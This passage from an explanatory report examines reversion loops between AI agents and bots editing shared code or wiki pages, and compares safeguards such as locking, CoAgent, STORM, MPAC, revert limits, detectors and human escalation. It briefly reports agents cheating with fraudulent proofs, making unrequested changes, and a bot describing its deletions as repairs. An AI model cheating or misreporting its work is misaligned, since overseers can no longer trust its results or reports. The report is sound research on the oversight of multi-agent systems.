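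A loop may be more likely on Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated alternative to Wikipedia. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the chatbot Grok now suggests and approves most changes, without people involved. Grok could approve a change, then later suggest and approve the opposite.

### Why no loop is on record

Loops may really be rare so far, because most of these agents worked for one person or company toward a common goal. But Carlini gave some agents jobs that could have clashed. One had to make the compiler run faster and another had to make it produce more efficient code, which usually slows a compiler down. Carlini reports no conflict between them.

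Some agents also cannot undo each other's work. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some objected when others cheated, but they could not remove the fraudulent proofs from the shared library.

Slow loops could go unnoticed in short projects. FrescoBot returned to Mathbot's list about every six weeks, so a two-week project might have ended before the first revert. But a loop as fast as the one between Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT would have repeated about 70 times in two weeks.

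Companies may also keep their logs private. OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done on the German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports growing concern that leading AI companies disclose too little about major security incidents.

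Finally, people may not have looked for loops. Carlini and Lin wanted to find out how much software a team of agents could build, and neither reports how many reversals occurred. Even on Wikipedia, where every edit is public, the FrescoBot loop went unnoticed for two and a half years.

Fast, damaging loops are probably rare in these projects, since otherwise someone would likely have noticed the broken software or the cost. But the lack of reports is very weak evidence about slow loops that do no obvious harm.

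### What a count would need

Finding identity reverts in code would be fairly easy, because Git identifies each version of a file by a hash of its contents. Carlini published the compiler's code and its history, and the Wikimedia Foundation published a list of the edits it had traced to OpenAI's agents, so researchers could start with those. They would also need to compare smaller blocks of lines, as Mediratta and colleagues did, since an agent may restore a few lines while changing others in the same file.

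Deciding which agents count as separate editors would be harder. Tsvetkova and colleagues treated bots with the same owner as one editor. Carlini's 16 agents all used the same model and worked across nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which started fresh. A researcher could count them as one editor, as 16 or as nearly 2,000. If they count as one, every revert between them becomes a self-revert and drops out of the data.

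The records would also need to show which changes came from an agent and whom the agent was working for. A Git history may show only the name of the person whose account the agent used.

Researchers would then have to separate conflicts from routine work. In one of Lin's projects, agents moved Cursor's own code from one software framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines and deleting about 193,000 over three weeks. Counting deleted lines could make this look like a huge conflict, just as counting reverts did with Addbot's migration. Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries to sort out such cases. For LLM agents, each agent's instructions would be better evidence, but these are often private.

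The count would also have to cover many edits. Geiger and Halfaker's lower estimate implies at most about one conflicting revert in 20,000 bot edits to articles, and their upper estimate at most one in 2,500. If LLM agents had the same rates, 15,000 edits, about the number on the German wiki, would contain 0.75 to 6 conflicting reverts on average. At the lower rate, researchers would need about 60,000 edits for a 95% chance of finding even one, if reverts were independent. They would probably need many more, because a single loop can produce dozens of reverts on one page and none on the others.

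## Which safeguards would stop a loop between agents?

The safeguards most likely to stop a loop are software that counts how often agents have undone the same change and a person who can alter the agents' instructions. Most of the tools researchers have built for agents with shared state deal with races instead, while others help agents with clashing instructions find out about each other. None of the published results below comes from a reversion loop between LLM agents, so we have to infer from each tool's design how it would handle one.

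### Tools that prevent races

Databases have long had to cope with programs that use the same records at the same time. There are three common approaches:

- **Locking.** A program locks the records it reads or changes, and keeps the locks until it finishes. Sometimes two programs each wait for a record that the other has locked, so neither can continue. This is a deadlock.
- **Optimistic checking.** Programs work without waiting. Before a program saves its changes, the database checks whether anything it read has changed in the meantime. If so, the program starts again.
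- **Merging.** Each program works on its own copy, and the copies are combined at the end, as with Git.

All three have drawbacks for LLM agents. Agents read widely and may work for minutes or hours, so their locks hold up everyone else, and starting again wastes a lot of expensive work. Merging is impossible for a live system that nobody can copy, and it checks only whether the texts fit together. In *REVGUARD*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents edit scientific documents and planted faults in the edits, such as changes nobody had requested. Git merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict, and 123 of the planted faults ended up in the documents.

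CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses the agents' own judgement to avoid most of the waiting and restarting. It works like this:

1. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order before they start, but lets them all work at once.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones.
3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. Notices never go the other way.
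4. The later agent decides whether the change affects its work, and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If two changes to the same thing happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, makes the earlier agent's change, and then reapplies the later one.

The last step works only if CoAgent can undo changes, so every tool that changes something must come with an action that reverses the change. CoAgent holds back actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or making a payment, until all the earlier agents have finished.

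In the Kubernetes example, one agent copied a faulty version of a service while another was repairing it. After a single notice that the version had changed, the copying agent corrected its copy with one command. Both agents finished in 33 seconds, compared with 50 seconds when they worked one after the other. Locking took 53 seconds and optimistic checking took 64, because the copying agent had to start again in both cases.

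Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks they had designed to interfere with each other, running each pair ten times. A trial passed if the result matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. CoAgent came within 5% of the success rate of agents working in turn, at 1.4 times their speed and 1.15 times their cost. The gap came from five trials in which an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

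Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic checking was slower than taking turns and cost 1.83 times as much.

### Shared files for coding agents

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, another system that lets several coding agents work on the same files. STORM applies a form of optimistic checking to each edit. If any file that an agent has read has since changed, STORM rejects the agent's next edit and shows the agent what changed. The agent can then adjust that edit without restarting the whole task.

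Liu and colleagues tested STORM by removing most of the code from 16 Python libraries and having agents rewrite it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for teams with separate copies and 66.4% for a single agent. With the two other models they tried, a single agent had a slightly higher average than STORM, but STORM passed more tests in total.

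AgentRoom (Cho and Lee, 2026) merges changes as agents type and lets them claim files, post messages and check what their teammates are doing. Its clearest benefit was that agents gave up less often. Single agents abandoned 31% of runs after writing little more than a stub, compared with 5% for pairs using AgentRoom.

On one large task, an LLM judge gave the pairs an average quality score of 0.67 out of 1. A single agent scored 0.54, and two agents whose separate work was merged at the end scored 0.46. The score also fell when more agents worked together, to 0.55 for three and 0.49 for four. These averages come from small numbers of runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

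AgentRoom's merging keeps everything that both agents type, even if the combined code makes no sense. Agents can claim files, but teammates can still edit them, so the claims rely on cooperation. Cho and Lee defend this choice by arguing that strict locks would have stopped agents from fixing bugs in each other's files.

### Why these tools would not end a loop

These tools try to ensure that agents working at the same time produce a result they could also have produced by working in turn. CoAgent comes with a proof that it does this under certain assumptions. But agents in a reversion loop may already be working in turn, with an accurate view of the file each time.

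Take the two agents that disagree about a time limit. Suppose the first raises it from 30 seconds to 60 on Monday, and the second lowers it back to 30 on Tuesday. None of the tools would object to the second change:

| Tool | What happens on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| Locking | The first agent released its lock on Monday, so the second can edit the file |
| Optimistic checking | The file hasn't changed since the second agent read it, so the edit goes through |
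| Merging | The second agent's copy already includes Monday's change, so its edit merges cleanly |
| CoAgent | The first agent has finished, so there is nothing to put in order |

If the first agent returns on Wednesday with the same instructions, it can raise the limit again, and every tool will accept that change too.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out. Their proof assumes that each agent can do its task whatever order the agents run in. If that isn't true, they consider the failure "one of specification, not of concurrency", meaning that someone has given the agents the wrong tasks.

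CoAgent can stop one kind of loop, in which agents keep reacting to notices of each other's changes. Suppose two numbers, x and y, both start at 16. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If each agent recalculates whenever the other changes a number, x becomes 8, y becomes 4, x becomes 2, y becomes 1, and they never finish. Under CoAgent's fixed order, the first agent sets x to 8, the second sets y to 4, and both stop because the first gets no notice of the second's change. But the fixed order ends the loop only within one session. If somebody runs the same two tasks again the next day, x becomes 2 and y becomes 1.

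STORM has a similar protection. After it rejects an agent's edit, it briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep making each other's edits out of date. It also requires agents to leave a short comment above each block of code they change, with their name and purpose. Other agents must leave the block alone unless their task explicitly requires a change. This could prevent accidental reversals, but the exception would cover an agent told to lower the time limit.

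### Helping agents whose instructions clash

If the problem lies in the instructions, it might help to let the agents discuss them. The best evidence on this comes from ParallACT, the set of paired coding requests. Mediratta and colleagues varied how much agents working at the same time were told about each other. The agents had separate copies of the code, so they couldn't get into a loop, but the results show whether contact helped them combine requests that interfered with each other.

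There were four ways to communicate. Agents used either a shared file or individual inboxes, and they either wrote whenever they liked or stopped at checkpoints to exchange plans. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 50 contradictory tasks, with the cost relative to one agent that had both requests:

| What the agents had | Both requests met | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
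| Knowledge that another agent was at work | 26% | 1.14 |
| Free messaging, shared file | 20% | 1.42 |
| Checkpoints, shared file | 22% | 1.63 |
| Free messaging, inboxes | 30% | 1.61 |
| Checkpoints, inboxes | 32% | 2.23 |
| Messaging and the other agent's request | 56% | 2.74 |

Agents that knew about the other agent solved only five more tasks out of 50, which could be chance (p = 0.18). For the open-weight models, knowing made no difference on average. Of the four ways to communicate, only checkpoints with inboxes did significantly better than no contact, and they nearly doubled the cost.

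Poor timing was a large part of the problem. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but they checked for messages mainly when they started and finished. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only about a fifth before making their first edit. More than a quarter of messages arrived after the other agent had finished. In a slow loop, where agents work weeks apart, nearly every message would come too late unless the next session started by reading the old ones.

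Agreement didn't guarantee success either. In 61% of the contradictory runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement, their changes still produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. Some pairs settled on a design and then both edited the same function. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

Giving each agent the other's request helped much more, but those agents were also told to solve both requests together and could wait up to 90 seconds for a message. We therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to knowing the other request. An agent that knows about a second request but is told to meet only its own might behave differently.

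The evidence that agents should choose an owner for disputed code is also weaker than the success rates suggest. In ParallACT, 61% of runs with an owner succeeded, compared with 29% of runs without one. Those rates fit 25 successes in 41 runs and 2 in 7, so the second rate is based on only seven runs. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 12% of the time. Agents may also choose an owner more easily when the task is easier, which could explain some of the gap.

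A coordinator is another option. One agent that received both requests and delegated them to two others succeeded on 58% of the contradictory tasks, at 1.58 times the cost of doing the work alone. But somebody has to collect the requests first, and Mediratta and colleagues doubt that one coordinator could do this for thousands of programmers.

In ParallACT, there was a solution that met both requests. If no such solution exists, the most the agents can do by communicating is recognise the problem and tell someone.

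### A formal way to raise a conflict

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes rules for agents that work for different people. Before changing anything, an agent announces what it plans to do and which files it will use. A central program, the coordinator, compares the announcements and sends a conflict report if two overlap. The agents can then accept or dispute each other's plans. If they can't agree, they can pass the dispute to an arbiter. If nobody settles it by a deadline, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed files.

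In one demonstration, a security agent planned to fix a login bug in two files, while a second agent planned to remove duplicated code from the same files. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent had edited anything. Both agents independently suggested doing the security fix first, and the second agent then based its work on the corrected files.

The evidence for MPAC is thin. The only controlled comparison is a single run of one task, in which three agents reviewed a change to a program. The agents took 132 seconds working one after another without MPAC, and 27 seconds working simultaneously with it. Any method that let them work in parallel would have saved some of that time. The comparison also measured only time, not the quality of the reviews. Qian and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration that such savings are possible.

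MPAC might also miss a slow loop. Announcements expire, so two agents that return to a file weeks apart may never have overlapping plans for the coordinator to report. However, MPAC records a hash of the affected files before and after every change, to reject edits based on an old version. A loop detector could use the same hashes to identify when a file returns to an earlier state.

### Limits on repeated reverts

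Several of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots already limit how often they revert the same person. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider implementing a limit on same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator*, a discussion from 2024 about a newer anti-vandalism tool, lists three examples:

- ClueBot NG reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day.
- ChenzwBot reverts a user only once per article.
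- Salebot does the same, unless someone else has also reverted that user there in the meantime.

Each limit would work better on some loops than on others. A daily limit on reverts would not have stopped FrescoBot and Mathbot, which reverted each other about once every six weeks. A permanent limit of one revert per page would have ended their loop after Mathbot restored the long links once and FrescoBot shortened them again.

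A limit also affects which version survives, and that may be the wrong one. If both programs have the same permanent limit, the one that made the first change always wins, because its opponent makes the first revert and so reaches the limit first. Under such a limit, Cyberbot II, the bot with the bug, would have won the dispute over the Central African Republic article. A daily limit on AnomieBOT alone would have cut the total from 41 reverts to about eight, but the reference would have been broken for most of the four days.

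An LLM agent could also avoid a limit by accident if each new session counts as a new editor, because its revert count would restart each time. According to Wikipedia's edit warring page, the three-revert rule applies to each person, however many accounts they use. A limit for agents could apply to each standing task or to the person who set it. The rule also counts several reverts in a row by one editor as a single revert. Counting agents' reverts the same way would be fairer to an agent that undoes a change in several small steps.

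### Detecting a repeated version

A detector can look for the pattern itself. Suppose it stores every value that the time limit has had. An edit that restores an earlier value counts as a revert, and the third revert triggers an alert. The table compares this with a detector that uses a hash of the whole file. The limit starts at 30 seconds, and a third agent adds a comment halfway through:

| Edit | Agent | Change | Reverts of the line | Reverts of the whole file |
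|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Raises the limit to 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | Lowers it to 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | Raises it to 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | C | Adds a comment elsewhere in the file | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | B | Lowers it to 30 | 3 (alert) | 2 |
| 6 | A | Raises it to 60 | 4 | 3 (alert) |

The whole-file detector misses edit 5, because the file has never before contained both the comment and a limit of 30. If the third agent added a new comment after every edit, this detector would never raise an alert. Checking single lines or small blocks is therefore safer, though it would also flag more coincidental matches.

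The same rule would have caught the dispute between FrescoBot and Mathbot after about six weeks instead of two and a half years, and the one between Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT after about seven hours instead of four days. But the detector has to keep its records between runs.

Checking code in advance could miss a loop between agents. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches the code of LLM agent projects for cycles that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 projects. Such a search can find an agent that might call the same tool forever, but two agents from separate projects could each pass the check and still undo each other's work.

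### False alarms

The detector would also flag routine maintenance, such as the notices that bots add to locked Wikipedia pages and later remove. If an administrator locks a page three times, the bots make six edits. The fourth triggers an alert because it is the third to restore an earlier version. A company would get similar false alarms if one agent added servers every morning and another removed them every evening.

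Such false alarms could easily outnumber the real ones. Geiger and Halfaker set aside about 88% of the quick, repeated reverts in their data as routine work on links and redirects. If they were right, a detector using those two conditions would have been wrong in at least that share of its alerts, and people would soon have learned to ignore it.

The detector could raise fewer false alarms by checking what prompted each edit. A new lock prompts each notice on the Wikipedia page, and the time of day prompts each change to the servers. In the loop over the time limit, the second agent's edit is the only relevant change between the first agent's edits. The detector could therefore ignore a revert that follows a new outside event, as long as the agents record what prompted their edits. It would still have to treat the failing test as part of the loop, because the second agent's edit caused the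 failure.

Even then, an alert should pause the agents so a person can decide what to do, rather than permanently block either of them. A false alarm would cause only a short delay.

### Ownership and escalation

Giving each setting an owner can prevent a loop from starting. Kubernetes records which program manages each field, but another program can override that record, so ownership settles a conflict only if it is enforced.

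Chen and colleagues tested a stricter version in their document experiment. Before an agent starts, RevGuard turns the user's instruction into a contract that lists the files the agent may change, the maximum number of lines, and any text it must keep. The agent can't loosen the contract while it has unsaved edits. In 360 attempts with contracts, none of the planted faults reached the final documents, while 132 did in 180 attempts with unrestricted edits. The agents completed 84% of the tasks with one version of the contracts and 89% with the other.

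A contract like this could stop an agent from changing the time limit while working on something else. It wouldn't stop an agent told to lower the limit, because the contract would authorise that edit. To protect the first agent's setting, whoever writes the second agent's contract would have to know that the setting matters to someone else.

The last safeguard has to be a person with authority over the agents' instructions. Each Wikipedia bot has a named operator whom other editors can contact, and LLM agents could have one too. An alert to that person should include the request each agent was given, the two competing versions, and how many times the agents have reverted each other. The agents' own summaries aren't enough because they can be misleading. Cyberbot II, for example, described its deletions as repairs.

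If the agents work for different people, one person may not be able to settle the dispute alone. The mathematicians and the link-fixers on Wikipedia negotiated for two months before they agreed on separate lists. An arbiter like the one MPAC provides could decide sooner, and in one MPAC demonstration the arbiter was an LLM agent. But if both agents resume with the same instructions, a ruling on which edit should stand will only pause the loop.
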